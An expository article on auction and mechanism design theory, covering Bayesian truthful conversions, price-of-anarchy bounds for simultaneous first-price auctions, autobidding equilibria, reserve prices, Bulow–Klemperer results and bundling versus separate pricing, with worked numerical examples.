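Several large gaps appear to have remained open in early December 2026. For deterministic mechanisms that are merely truthful, no known proof rules out matching the algorithms' guarantees in large auctions, including the 50% for subadditive bidders. The two-bidder case is also unsettled. No known truthful mechanism with polynomial communication beats 50% for two XOS bidders, and no known deterministic one beats 50% for two submodular bidders.

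For dominant-strategy mechanisms and subadditive bidders, the lower bound of order $(m/\gamma)^{1/5}$ is probably not tight, but Qiu's method cannot raise it beyond about $m^{1/3}$, because a single-round algorithm already achieves that factor. With randomisation and no knowledge of the distribution, the best known factors are of order $\log\log m$ for XOS bidders and $(\log\log m)^3$ for subadditive ones, and a constant factor may be possible for both.

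## Giving up dominant-strategy truthfulness

An auction that makes honesty a dominant strategy can lose a large share of the welfare when there are many items, as Qiu's limits show. A seller can relax this requirement in two ways. If the seller knows the distribution of the bidders' valuations, it can use a Bayesian truthful auction, in which honesty is best only on average. Or it can run a simple auction that is not truthful at all and leave the bidders to work out what to bid.

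### Repairing an algorithm on average

Suppose each bidder's valuation is a single number, the value of winning. Dominant-strategy truthfulness then requires a monotone rule. Bayesian truthfulness requires only that a bidder's chance of winning, averaged over the other bidders' possible values, does not fall as its bid rises. *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Hartline and Lucier, 2009) showed how to give any algorithm this property without lowering its average welfare.

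Take a bidder whose value is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3:

| Bid | Chance of winning under the algorithm | Chance after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 40% | 50% |

A bid of 3 wins less often than a bid of 2, so no payments can make the algorithm truthful. To fix this, the auctioneer replaces any bid of 2 or 3 with a new random draw from those two values before running the algorithm. Both bids then win half the time. The average value the bidder gets from these bids rises from 1.20 to 1.25, because some wins move from the lower value to the higher one.

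The other bidders' chances stay the same, because the algorithm still receives a 2 as often as a 3. The auctioneer can therefore correct each bidder's chances separately. If the auctioneer knew how the bids were distributed, this would work for the channel auction described earlier, in which displacement made the rule non-monotone.

The payments are also random and are correct only on average. To find a winner's payment, the auctioneer reruns the algorithm with a lower bid for that winner and new draws for the rivals. The winner may pay its whole bid or nothing, and sometimes the seller pays the winner.

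A larger drawback is that the repair preserves welfare only on average. Suppose the auctioneer has to treat all bids between 1 and 100 alike. The algorithm may then treat a bidder who values the item at 100 as if she had bid 1, and give the item to a rival who values it at 2. In that case the repaired algorithm achieves only 2% of the optimal welfare, even if the original always achieved at least half.

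The auctioneer does not know the chances of winning and must estimate them by running the algorithm on sampled values. Hartline and Lucier prove that the number of runs is polynomial in the number of bidders and in $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss of total welfare. With 10 bidders, values between 0 and 1, and a permitted loss of 0.1, the auctioneer needs about 100 billion runs by their formulas before the auction opens. Even then, the auction is only nearly truthful. To remove the small remaining gains from lying, the auctioneer must sometimes use a cruder rule that is certain to be monotone.

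### Matching bidders to substitutes

Redrawing bids within an interval requires an order from low to high, which valuations of several items do not have. Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian (2015), in *Bayesian incentive compatibility via matchings*, replaced the intervals with a small artificial market for each bidder. The steps, in the form given in *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (2019), are:

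1. Draw several *surrogates* from the distribution of the bidder's valuation. One of them will take the bidder's place in the algorithm.
2. Draw *replicas* from the same distribution, one fewer than the surrogates, and mix the bidder's reported valuation in among them.
3. Work out how much each replica would value, on average, what the algorithm gives each surrogate.
4. Match every replica to a different surrogate so that the total value is as high as possible, and charge the bidder the VCG price for its surrogate.
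5. Do the same for every other bidder, then run the algorithm on the matched surrogates.

For example, suppose Red can use one of two items, *a* or *b*. Red is equally likely to be keen, valuing *a* at 20 and *b* at 10, or mild, valuing *a* at 15 and *b* at 10. The algorithm gives item *a* to a keen bidder 20% of the time and to a mild bidder 60% of the time. Otherwise, the bidder gets *b*.

| | Average value of what a keen surrogate gets | Average value of what a mild surrogate gets |
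|---|---|---|
| Keen replica | 12 | 16 |
| Mild replica | 11 | 13 |

If the auctioneer ran the algorithm without payments, a keen Red would claim to be mild. Suppose instead that Red truthfully reports being keen, the auctioneer draws one mild replica, and there is one surrogate of each kind. The best matching gives Red the mild surrogate, for a total value of 16 + 11 = 27 instead of 12 + 13 = 25. The mild replica gets 11 but would have had 13 without Red, so Red pays 2 and makes an average profit of 14. Claiming to be mild would not help, because Red would then get either the mild surrogate for 2, again making 14, or the keen one for nothing, making only 12.

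Red does best by reporting honestly because VCG is truthful and the artificial market is small enough to solve exactly. The other bidders are again unaffected, because Red's surrogate is another random draw from Red's distribution. This holds because Red is equally likely to be any of the replicas and each surrogate is matched to exactly one replica.

Red may not find a suitable surrogate when there are only two, but when there are many, most replicas have one close to their own type. Matching replicas to surrogates of similar type would then roughly reproduce the algorithm's welfare, and the best matching does at least as well.

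### The price in samples

The number of surrogates depends on how varied the valuations are. *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (Dughmi, Hartline and colleagues, 2017) quotes a bound for values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If two numbers can describe a valuation, about 4,000 surrogates keep the loss per bidder below 0.1. If it takes ten numbers, the bound rises to about $10^{14}$.

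The third step has a subtler problem. The auctioneer can only estimate the average values by running the algorithm many times, and any error may leave a bidder with a small gain from lying. Dughmi and colleagues remove this problem with a method that makes random choices with exactly the right probabilities, even though the averages are unknown. Suppose two surrogates are worth 0.6 and 0.3 on average to a replica, but nobody knows these figures. The auctioneer picks a surrogate at random, runs the algorithm once, and finds the outcome's value $v$ to the replica. It accepts the surrogate with probability $v$ and otherwise starts again. This selects the better surrogate exactly twice as often as the other.

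The mechanism uses a more elaborate version, which selects a surrogate with average value $v$ and price $p$ with probability proportional to $e^{(v-p)/\delta}$. A small $\delta$ makes it very likely to select the best surrogate. This lottery exactly maximizes profit plus a bonus for randomness, so the truthfulness proof for fixed ranges of lotteries applies. The mechanism is exactly Bayesian truthful and runs in polynomial time, but the polynomial is very large. For 4,000 surrogates and a further loss of 0.1, the formula gives at least $10^{18}$ runs to place a single replica, ignoring constants.

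For auctions of many items, even the polynomial bound no longer holds. If a buyer's values for 100 goods are independent and each is either high or low, the buyer has $2^{100}$ possible types, although 100 probabilities describe the whole distribution. *The Complexity of Black-Box Mechanism Design with Priors* (Gergatsouli, Lucier and Tzamos, 2019) gives the example of a cloud-computing platform with one large client who rents many kinds of virtual machine. An engineering team supplies an algorithm that finds feasible allocations, and the pricing team can run it but cannot see the hardware limits behind it. The paper proves that, with $n$ kinds of machine, any truthful conversion that runs in polynomial time must reduce the average welfare of some algorithms by a factor of order $n^{1/4}$, even though the client's values for different machines add up.

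The Bayesian conversions are therefore most useful when each bidder has one number to report or only a few possible types. They are not a practical way to use the 50% algorithms for subadditive bidders in an auction of 100 items.

### No general conversion for dominant strategies

Shuchi Chawla, Nicole Immorlica and Brendan Lucier proved in *On the Impossibility of Black-Box Transformations in Mechanism Design* (2011) that no such conversion exists for dominant strategies, even when each bidder reports only one number. Every conversion weakens some algorithm's worst-case guarantee by a factor that grows like a power of the number of bidders. The result applies to conversions that can run the algorithm on any bids but don't know which sets of winners are feasible.

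Suksompong (2017), in *On Black-Box Transformations in Downward-Closed Environments*, gives a related proof that is easy to follow with numbers. Suppose there are 400 bidders, and each values winning at either 1 or 2. They form three groups: 200 in group A, 100 in B and 100 in C. The algorithm nearly always serves everyone in B and C. It makes an exception for one special list of bids, in which everyone in A and B bids 2 and everyone in C bids 1. There it serves 101 particular members of A and all of C, for a total of 302 instead of 300. A truthful mechanism that always matches the algorithm's welfare would run into trouble as follows:

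1. On the special list, the mechanism must choose the same winners as the algorithm, so everyone in B loses.
2. Lower one B bidder's value to 1. That bidder lost with a bid of 2, so a monotone rule must still reject it. The algorithm now serves B and C for 299, but without this bidder the two groups are worth only 298. The mechanism must therefore still pick its winners from the 101 members of A and group C.
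3. Lower half of group B in this way, one at a time. The same argument applies at every step.
4. Now 150 bidders in B and C bid 1, and the mechanism does not know which are which. To find the 101 members of A, it would have to discover the special list by guessing which 50 of these bidders to raise to 2. There are about $2\times10^{40}$ possibilities.

Suksompong also shows that a mechanism cannot always keep even a constant fraction of the algorithm's welfare if the ratio between the high and low values grows more slowly than the number of bidders. It can if the ratio grows at least as fast. General conversions exist for problems that treat all bidders symmetrically.

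The contrast is partly due to different measures of welfare. Hartline and Lucier's Bayesian conversion preserves average welfare, whereas the impossibility proofs concern welfare in the worst case or on every list of bids. The Bayesian conversion fails by that standard too. A fairer comparison would judge dominant-strategy conversions on average welfare as well. Gergatsouli and colleagues proved that these conversions cannot preserve it if they produce mechanisms that optimise exactly over a range of lotteries, where the loss is again of order $n^{1/4}$. They conjectured, but did not prove, that the same is true of all dominant-strategy mechanisms.

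### One first-price auction per item

A seller who gives up truthfulness altogether can run a much simpler auction. Each bidder submits one bid per item, and the highest bidder on each item wins it and pays the amount they bid. With 100 items, each bidder sends 100 numbers instead of $2^{100}$, and the auctioneer only has to find the highest bid on each item. Anyone who bids the full value of an item makes no profit on it, so bidders will bid less and may misjudge what others will bid.

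Predictions for such auctions usually assume an *equilibrium*, in which each bidder's strategy is a best reply to the others'. The strategies may involve random bids. The *price of anarchy* is the ratio of the optimal welfare to the welfare of the worst equilibrium.

With submodular or XOS bidders, every equilibrium achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the optimum. The proof is based on what bidder $i$ could earn by bidding for $O_i$, the bundle it receives in the optimal allocation. Let $a_{ij}$ be the entry for item $j$ on the price list that gives $O_i$ its full value, so any part of the bundle is worth at least the sum of its items' entries. Let $p_j$ be the highest bid on item $j$ in equilibrium.

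Bidder $i$ could bid on each item in $O_i$ at random, choosing a bid of $b$ with probability density $1/(a_{ij}-b)$ for $b$ between 0 and $(1-1/e)\,a_{ij}$. If $p_j$ lies in this range, the average profit from item $j$ is at least

$$\int_{p_j}^{(1-1/e)a_{ij}} (a_{ij}-b)\,\frac{1}{a_{ij}-b}\;db \;=\; \Big(1-\frac1e\Big)a_{ij}-p_j .$$

If $p_j$ is higher, the right-hand side is negative and the bidder loses nothing, so the bound still holds. For an item with an entry of 10, the bidder would choose a random bid between 0 and 6.32 and earn 3.32 on average if the highest competing bid were 3.

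In equilibrium, each bidder earns at least as much as it would by deviating. Adding this up over all bidders and items gives

$$\text{total profit} \;\ge\; \Big(1-\frac1e\Big)\,\text{optimum} \;-\; \sum_j p_j .$$

The winners pay their own bids, so $\sum_j p_j$ is the seller's revenue. Welfare is the bidders' profit plus this revenue, so it is at least 63% of the optimum. The bound holds because bidders could easily have bought their optimal shares if prices are low, and revenue is already high if prices are high.

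The argument also works when bidders know only the distributions of each other's valuations. A bidder then does not know its optimal share, but it can sample valuations for the others from these distributions, as in the proof for posted prices.

For subadditive bidders, *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012) proves a 50% guarantee using a different deviation. The bidder draws its bids for the items in its share from the distribution of its rivals' highest bids. It then wins at least half of the share's value on average, as with the random scores used earlier to assign items to subadditive buyers.

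Neither guarantee can be improved for this format. *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* (2013) constructs equilibria with losses that match the guarantees, even though the bidders know each other's valuations.

### Why complements ruin it

Suppose Green values a complete set of 100 items at 10 and anything less at 0, while Red values any one of the items at 1. Green should get everything. But Red needs only one item, so Green has to outbid Red on all 100 to be sure of winning the set.

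In one equilibrium, Red picks an item at random and bids between 0 and 0.10 for it. Green submits zero bids 90% of the time, and otherwise bids the same random amount, up to 0.10, on every item. The probabilities are:

$$\Pr[\text{Red's bid}\le x]=\frac{99x}{10-x}, \qquad \Pr[\text{Green's bid per item}\le x]=\frac{0.9}{1-x}.$$

If Green bids 0.05 per item, for example, it wins the whole set about half the time and makes a profit of 5. Otherwise it pays 4.95 for 99 useless items. The gains and losses cancel out on average, as they do for every other bid up to 0.10, so Green has no reason to bid more often. Red makes an average profit of 0.90 with any positive bid in its range and cannot do better.

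Green wins the set only about 5% of the time. Average welfare is about 1.5, or 15% of the optimum, and enlarging the example can make that share arbitrarily small.

Tim Roughgarden proved in 2014 that changing the auction format does not help as long as bids stay short. An auction with short bids, called a simple auction, has far fewer bid parameters than bundles. For general valuations, every simple auction can have equilibria whose share of the optimum falls towards zero as the number of items grows. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen take such results as evidence that some auctions need complicated bids to guarantee a worthwhile outcome.

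The proof uses equilibria to communicate. For subadditive bidders, two kinds of market are very hard to tell apart, although the optimum in one is about twice as high as in the other. Suppose a simple auction guaranteed 60% of the optimum in every equilibrium. An outsider who knew all the valuations could announce an equilibrium, and each bidder could privately check that its own strategy was a best reply. The bidders could then tell from the equilibrium's welfare which kind of market they were in. The announcement would be short because the bids are short. If the strategies are random, a short approximation is enough. But known limits on communication show that no short announcement can distinguish the two kinds of market, even if the announcer knows all the valuations, so no such auction can exist.

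Simultaneous first-price auctions therefore have the best guarantee of any simple auction for subadditive bidders. For submodular bidders, *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) reports that the communication limits rule out only guarantees above $1-1/(2e)$, or about 82%, so another simple format might beat 63%.

### Do bidders reach an equilibrium?

The proof of the 63% guarantee does not need bidders to find an equilibrium, which they may be unable to do. The deviation it uses depends on a bidder's own share of the optimum but not on its rivals' bids. If the same auction is repeated many times, the guarantee therefore holds on average as long as each bidder's average earnings are at least what they would have been had it used that deviation every time.

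Learning algorithms with *no regret* meet this condition. In the long run, they do about as well as the best fixed strategy would have done, even if the bids never settle. This is still hard for a bidder in a large auction, because it does not know its optimal share, and with 100 items there are $2^{100}$ possible shares.

Online advertising is the obvious place to test the assumption, because software does much of the bidding. In *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026) cite industry data that put the share of advertisers relying on automated bidding on platforms such as Google above 70%. They study bidders with fixed budgets and count each bidder's value only up to its budget. The guarantee for simultaneous first-price auctions is 46% for XOS bidders. For subadditive bidders they prove 33%, and the true figure may be as high as 46%.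 These guarantees apply to the long-run average of no-regret learning.

The guarantee also depends on what the bidding software maximises. Suppose it sets bids by multiplying all of the advertiser's values by a single number. If it maximises profit within a budget, the 46% guarantee still holds when values add up, but first-price auctions have no guarantee if it maximises the value won and treats money only as a limit.

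### Hard-to-find equilibria in automated bidding

Many advertisers do give their software that kind of goal, which is to win as much value as possible without total payments exceeding total value. In equilibrium, second-price auctions with such bidders guarantee half of the optimal welfare, and they can lose the other half. Suppose Red values the views in advertising slot A at \$100 and those in slot B at \$1, while Blue wants only B, at \$100. Nobody competes for A, so Red gets it for nothing. Red's program can then win B for \$100, because Red's total value is \$101 and Blue's program cannot pay more than \$100. The resulting welfare is \$101, while the optimum is \$200.

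Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* that it is NP-hard in general for a platform to steer the programs towards a better equilibrium. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an equilibrium with noticeably more than half the welfare of the best one. Even deciding whether any equilibrium achieves noticeably more than half of the optimal welfare is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues consider a guarantee of one half "hardly reassuring" because global advertising spending passed \$1 trillion in 2024.

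Finding even one equilibrium can also be hard. The problem is *PPAD-hard*, which means that a fast method for it would also solve many other problems that always have a solution but have no known fast way to find it. Anagnostides and colleagues' proof uses markets in which one equilibrium is easy to find and only the good ones are hard to find, so it does not depend on this difficulty.

The 50% guarantee still holds despite these results. Anagnostides and colleagues cite a proof that certain simple learning programs achieve half of the optimal welfare even if they never reach an equilibrium. But the results limit how much more a platform can promise, because for a broad class of learning behaviour, finding a sequence of bids with more than about 82% of the optimal welfare is still NP-hard.

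The guarantee rises to 75% if the platform can estimate every advertiser's value to within 50% and uses the estimates as minimum prices. In the example, Red would have to pay \$50 for A and could then afford only about half of the views in B, for a total of about \$150. With estimates this accurate, it is again NP-hard to find an equilibrium that is reliably better than 75% of the best one.

### Large markets

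The losses can disappear when many bidders compete for the same goods. Suppose first that only two bidders, Red and Blue, compete for two identical units, and every winner pays the highest losing bid for each unit. Red values the first unit at 10 and the second at 9, and Blue wants one unit, which it values at 6. If both bid truthfully, Red wins both units at 6 each and makes a profit of 7. If Red instead bids for only one unit, Blue wins the other and there is no losing bid, so Red pays nothing and makes a profit of 10. Welfare falls from 19 to 16.

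Now suppose there are hundreds of units and a thousand other bids, spaced 0.01 apart. If Red drops its bid for a second unit, the price falls by only 0.01. Red gains from this only if it values that unit at less than 0.01 above the price. The unit then goes to the highest losing bidder, who values it almost as much, so the lie reduces welfare by less than 0.01.

Jeroen Swinkels proved in 2001 that the share of welfare lost in such auctions tends to zero as the number of bidders grows, even if bidders' values come from different distributions and each bidder wants several units. The theorem also covers auctions in which winners pay their own bids. Bidders in these auctions don't bid their true values, however large the market, but in a large market they can predict the lowest winning bid fairly well. Those with higher values bid just above it and win, so the allocation is still nearly efficient.

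Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-Proofness in the Large*, propose a test that an auction passes if honesty is the best strategy for a bidder who takes prices as given. An auction with one price for all winners passes, because a bidder who cannot change the price wants every unit it values above that price, and honest bids win those units. A pay-your-bid auction fails, because such a bidder would rather bid just above the expected price than bid its true value.

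The losses vanish when each bidder is small compared with the supply and demand for the goods it wants. Having many bidders in the market does not guarantee this. If a thousand Greens and a thousand Reds compete in pairs, each pair for its own set of 100 items, the market has 2,000 bidders, but each pair can still be stuck in the same bad equilibrium and lose 85% of the optimum.

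## Near-optimal revenue from simple prices

If a seller has one item and knows the distributions of the bidders' values, Roger Myerson's auction earns the highest possible average revenue. With several items, the best auction is usually unknown, and sellers have to rely on simpler prices.

### Myerson's auction

Suppose a seller facing one buyer lowers the price slightly from $v$. A buyer whose value is just below $v$ now buys, but every buyer with a higher value pays slightly less. Let $F(v)$ be the probability that the buyer's value is below $v$, and $f(v)$ the density at $v$. The net gain per additional sale is then

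$$\varphi(v) = v - \frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)},$$

which Myerson called the *virtual value*. He proved that the average revenue of any truthful auction in which losers pay nothing equals the average virtual value of the winner, counting zero when nobody wins. The best auction therefore sells to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or to nobody if all virtual values are negative, and charges the critical payment. A distribution is regular if the virtual value never falls as the value rises, which makes this rule monotone. For other distributions, the seller first averages the virtual values over certain ranges so that they never fall, a step called *ironing*.

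For example, suppose Red's value is uniform between 0 and 100 and Blue's between 0 and 200. Their virtual values are $2v-100$ and $2v-200$. If Red bids 80 and Blue bids 120, the virtual values are 60 and 40, so Red wins with the lower bid and pays 70. Favouring Red loses money here, since Blue would have paid 100, but it raises revenue on average by making Blue bid against a stronger rival. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen give such outcomes as one reason the auction may be too inscrutable to use.

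A simpler auction gives each bidder a *reserve price*, usually the price that would earn the most from that bidder alone. The highest bidder who meets its own reserve wins, and pays that reserve or the highest other qualifying bid, whichever is larger. The *t*-level auctions described earlier extend this idea. Their successive minimum prices sort each bidder's values into bands of similar virtual value, and with one level they are the same as reserve prices. For Red and Blue, the average revenues are:

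| Auction | Prices to set | Average revenue | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myerson's auction | Two whole functions | 64.6 | 100% |
| Two levels each (Red 50 and 75, Blue 100 and 125) | 4 | 64.1 | 99% |
| One reserve each (Red 50, Blue 100) | 2 | 62.5 | 97% |
| One common reserve (75) | 1 | 55.7 | 86% |
| No reserve | 0 | 41.7 | 65% |

For regular distributions, one reserve per bidder guarantees 50% of the optimal revenue for any number of bidders, and a well-chosen common reserve guarantees about 37%. *Simple versus Optimal Mechanisms* (Hartline and Roughgarden, 2009) proved a 25% guarantee for a common reserve, the best known at the time. The number of levels a *t*-level auction needs for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of bidders.

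The loss can reach 50% when one bidder's value is predictable and another's is not. Suppose Red always values the item at 1, and Blue's value is at least 1 and exceeds any larger number $x$ with probability just under $1/x$. Blue's best reserve is 1, but a price of 1,000 would earn almost as much from Blue alone. With both reserves at 1, Blue wins and pays 1. The seller would earn almost 2 on average by offering the item to Blue at 1,000 and, if Blue refuses, to Red at 1. A higher reserve for Blue would fix this case, but Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen report that even with two bidders, no choice of reserves guarantees more than 50% of the optimal revenue.

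Simulations based on search advertising suggest much smaller losses. In *Practical versus Optimal Mechanisms*, Shen and Tang (2017) removed bidders below their reserves, then ranked the rest by a weighted average of value and virtual value. This is the auction with one reserve per bidder when all the weight is on value, and Myerson's auction when it is all on virtual value. Equal weights guarantee 67% of the optimal revenue for the narrower class of distributions that includes the uniform, normal and exponential.

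Researchers fitted distributions to two weeks of bids from a major Chinese-language search engine and simulated auctions of three advertising slots for its 100 most profitable keywords, with nearly 500 bidders per keyword on average. Revenue and welfare both stayed within about 5% of their highest levels at every weighting. The fitted distributions were not even regular, so the theoretical guarantees did not apply. Competition among so many bidders accounts for most of this result, so losses may be larger in a market with two or three bidders.

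### One more bidder instead of a reserve

Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved in 1996 that a seller can replace the optimal reserve with one more bidder. If the bidders' values are independent draws from the same regular distribution, a second-price auction with $n+1$ bidders and no reserve earns at least as much as the optimal auction with $n$ bidders. For values uniform between 0 and 100, the numbers are:

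| Original bidders | Optimal revenue | Revenue with one more bidder and no reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 41.7 | 50.0 |

The proof is short. Among auctions that always sell the item, the second-price auction earns the most, because the highest bidder also has the highest virtual value. Another auction that always sells the item runs the optimal auction on the first $n$ bidders and, if the item remains unsold, gives it to the extra bidder for free. This earns the optimal revenue from $n$ bidders, so the second-price auction with $n+1$ bidders earns at least as much.

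Regularity is essential. If a buyer values the item at 100 with probability 1% and at 0 otherwise, a price of 100 earns 1 on average. A second-price auction with two such buyers earns only 0.01 on average, because both must have the high value at once.

When the bidders differ, a seller can duplicate each of them. In the earlier example, adding a second Red and a second Blue and dropping the reserves gives average revenue of 85.8, above the original optimum of 64.6. Hartline and Roughgarden proved that duplicating every bidder guarantees at least 33% of the original optimum when each bidder wants one thing and the values come from the narrower class of distributions. This holds even if the seller can serve only certain sets of bidders together.

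Given these results, a seller may gain more from attracting one more serious bidder than from studying the market to find the right reserve price. Attracting a bidder also requires no knowledge of the distribution of bidders' values.

### Separate prices or one bundle

Suppose a seller has several items and one *additive* buyer, whose value for a bundle is the sum of their values for its items. Selling each item at its own best price may not be optimal, even if the values are also independent, so that neither the buyer's preferences nor the probabilities connect the items.

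Selling items separately is not always optimal. Suppose a buyer values each of two items at 1 or 2, independently and with equal chance. Separate prices earn 1 per item on average, or 2 in total. A price of 3 for the pair earns 2.25 on average, because the buyer refuses only when both items are worth 1 to them, which happens a quarter of the time. The pair is worth exactly 3 half the time, so its total value is easier to predict than the value of each item.

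If each item is instead worth 0 or 1, selling the items separately earns more than selling them as a pair. Pricing each item at 1 earns 1 in total, while pricing the pair at 1 earns 0.75, and pricing it at 2 earns 0.50.

Sometimes neither is best, as the last three rows of this table show:

| Value of the first item | Value of the second item | Separate prices | One bundle | A better menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
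| 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 2.00 | 2.25 | None |
| 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | None |
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0, 1 or 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.44 |
| 1 or 2 | 1 or 3 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.63 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.544 | 0.549 |

In the third row, the better menu offers either item for 2 or both for 3. The menu in the last row offers either item for 0.67 or both for 0.86.

The best menu for the fourth row includes a lottery. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2013), in *The Complexity of Optimal Mechanism Design*, show that this menu offers both items for 4, or the first item and a 50% chance of the second for 2.50. A buyer with values of 2 and 1 takes the lottery. Offering both items for 3 would earn more from this buyer, but buyers who value the second item at 3 would then also pay 3 instead of 4. The 50% chance is worth 0.50 to someone who values the second item at 1, but it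 doesn't draw the other buyers away from the full bundle. Without lotteries, the most any menu can earn here is 2.50.

### Why the best menu is out of reach

For some distributions of the buyer's values, a seller with just two items would have to offer infinitely many lotteries to maximize revenue. Sergiu Hart and Philip Reny showed that the optimal revenue can also fall when the buyer's values rise, so a seller can't rely on intuition about demand to find the best menu.

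Finding the best menu is also computationally hard. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that it is *#P-hard* for a single additive buyer when each item has two possible values, with known probabilities that can differ between items. With $n$ items, there are $2^n$ possible kinds of buyer. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP, which is thought to be harder than finding one solution. Even deciding whether a particular kind of buyer should get a particular item is #P-hard.

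Under a standard assumption about counting problems, no fast method can both find and run an optimal auction in this setting. This holds for auctions of every format, truthful or not. The definition includes the bidders' computation, because otherwise a seller could make an auction look easy by leaving the hard part to the bidders.

Their proof uses items with different distributions. Liu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values*, showed in October 2026 that the problem stays #P-hard when all the values are independent draws from one distribution, if the number of possible values can grow. Their construction shows where the counting comes in:

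1. Suppose two items are each worth 1.50 or 2.50 with equal chance. A bundle price of 3 always sells and earns 3. A price of 4 sells three times out of four and also earns 3.
2. Now add a small chance of values close to 2, such as 1.99 or 2.02. A buyer with two such values pays 4 only if they add up to at least 4.
3. After a suitable adjustment to the other numbers, the price of 4 earns more only if enough combinations of these values reach the total.
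4. With many items there are exponentially many combinations, and counting those that reach a given total is #P-hard.

Most of the proof shows that no other menu, including one with lotteries, can earn more revenue than the better of the two prices. The optimal sale is therefore simple, with a single price for everything, but finding out which of the two known prices is better is still hard.

Liu and colleagues also completely solved the case of two possible values, for any number of additive buyers and items. Each item that somebody values highly goes to a buyer who values it highly. The remaining items either stay unsold or all go to the buyer with the most items that only that buyer values highly. This auction is deterministic and dominant-strategy truthful, and no other dominant-strategy truthful auction earns more, even with lotteries.

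With more possible values, requiring dominant strategies can itself make the problem harder. For two items and many buyers, an algorithm can compute the revenue of the best Bayesian truthful auction in polynomial time, but computing the revenue of the best dominant-strategy auction is #P-hard.

These are obstacles to finding the exact optimum, and they leave plenty of room for good approximations.

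### The better of the two

Sergiu Hart and Noam Nisan began the systematic comparison of simple and optimal selling methods in *Approximate Revenue Maximization with Multiple Items* (2012). They found that neither pricing items separately nor selling them all as one bundle guarantees a constant share of the optimal revenue as the number of items grows.

The bundle fails when most of the revenue comes from rare, high values. Suppose there are 100 items, and item $i$ is worth $2^i$ with probability $2^{-i}$ and otherwise nothing. Separate prices earn 1 per item, or 100 in total, which equals the buyer's average value for all the items together. No bundle price earns more than 4. The buyer's total value varies so much that a low price captures little of it when it is high, and the bundle rarely sells at a high price.

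Pricing items separately loses revenue when a buyer's total value is predictable but the individual values are not. If the values of 100 items are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best separate prices earn 25 on average. A single price of 45 for all the items sells about 96% of the time and earns 43 on average. With other distributions, the loss can be larger, growing with the logarithm of the number of items.

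Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues (2014) proved in *A Simple and Approximately Optimal Mechanism for an Additive Buyer* that, for one additive buyer with independent values, the better of the two methods always earns at least 1/6 of the optimum. Let $r_i$ be the most that item $i$ can earn on its own, and let $r$ be the sum of these amounts, which is the most that separate prices can earn. The proof divides the values into a *core* of ordinary values, which are at most $r$, and a *tail* of rare values above $r$.

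1. **Splitting the optimum.** The best auction earns at most what an auction could earn from the tail items, plus the average total value of the core items. This is generous to the optimum, because it assumes that the seller collects the entire core value.
2. **The tail.** A price of $r$ on item $i$ cannot earn more than $r_i$, so the item is in the tail with probability at most $r_i/r$. These probabilities add up to at most 1. When one item is in the tail, there is therefore on average at most one other. Any auction of $k$ items earns at most $k$ times as much as separate prices, and averaging over the possible sets of tail items limits the tail's contribution to $2r$.
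3. **The core.** No core value exceeds $r$, which limits the variance of item $i$'s core value to $2r\,r_i$. The values are independent, so the variance of their total is at most $2r^2$. If the total averages $C$, it falls to $C-2r$ or below at most half the time, by Chebyshev's inequality. A bundle price of $C-2r$ therefore earns at least half of $C-2r$, so $C$ is at most twice the bundle revenue plus $2r$.

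The third step follows the version in Goldner (2022), in *Selling Separately or Bundling*. Adding up the parts gives

$$\text{optimum} \;\le\; 4\times\text{separate revenue} + 2\times\text{bundle revenue},$$

which is at most six times the better of the two.

The factor of 6 fell to 5.2 in 2015 and stayed there until autumn 2026, when three groups improved it at almost the same time. Google researchers reached 3.52 with a proof that their AI system found autonomously. *A Bulow–Klemperer Theorem for Bundling and Improved Approximation Bounds for Simple Auctions* (Huang, 2026) proved 2.645, using an argument that ChatGPT-6 Astra had helped to refine. *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions* (Giannakopoulos and Hahn, 2026) proved 2.5, the best factor so far. It also constructed a market in which the better of the two methods falls short of the optimal revenue by a factor of 2.19,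 so the best possible guarantee lies between 40% and 46% of the optimal revenue.

Some special cases have better guarantees:

| Setting (one additive buyer, independent values) | Method | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|
| Any distributions | Better of the two | 40% |
| Any distributions, 100 items | Separate prices | 19% |
| Same distribution for every item | Better of the two | 47% |
| Same distribution for every item | One bundle | 40% |
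| Two items with the same distribution | Separate prices | 78% |
| Regular distributions | One bundle | 50% |

Giannakopoulos and Hahn proved that the 78% is exact, after Hart and Nisan showed in 2012 that the true figure lay between 73% and 78%. The 50% that Huang proved for regular distributions also cannot be improved.

All these results assume that the item values are independent. If they are correlated, neither method nor any other sale without lotteries guarantees a fixed share of the optimum, even with two items. This is a serious limitation in practice, since a rich or keen buyer will often value everything more highly.

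### One more buyer for the bundle

Huang's 50% guarantee comes from a bundle version of Bulow and Klemperer's result. For any number of items with independent, regular values, a second-price auction of the bundle between two identical buyers earns at least as much as the optimal menu for one buyer. With two items whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the auction earns 0.77, compared with 0.55 for the optimal menu. The best bundle price for a single buyer therefore earns at least half the optimum, because the seller could offer the bundle to one real buyer and simulate the other.

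Applying the original theorem to the bundle does not prove this, because it would compare the auction only with the best bundle price, and because a sum of regular values is not always regular.

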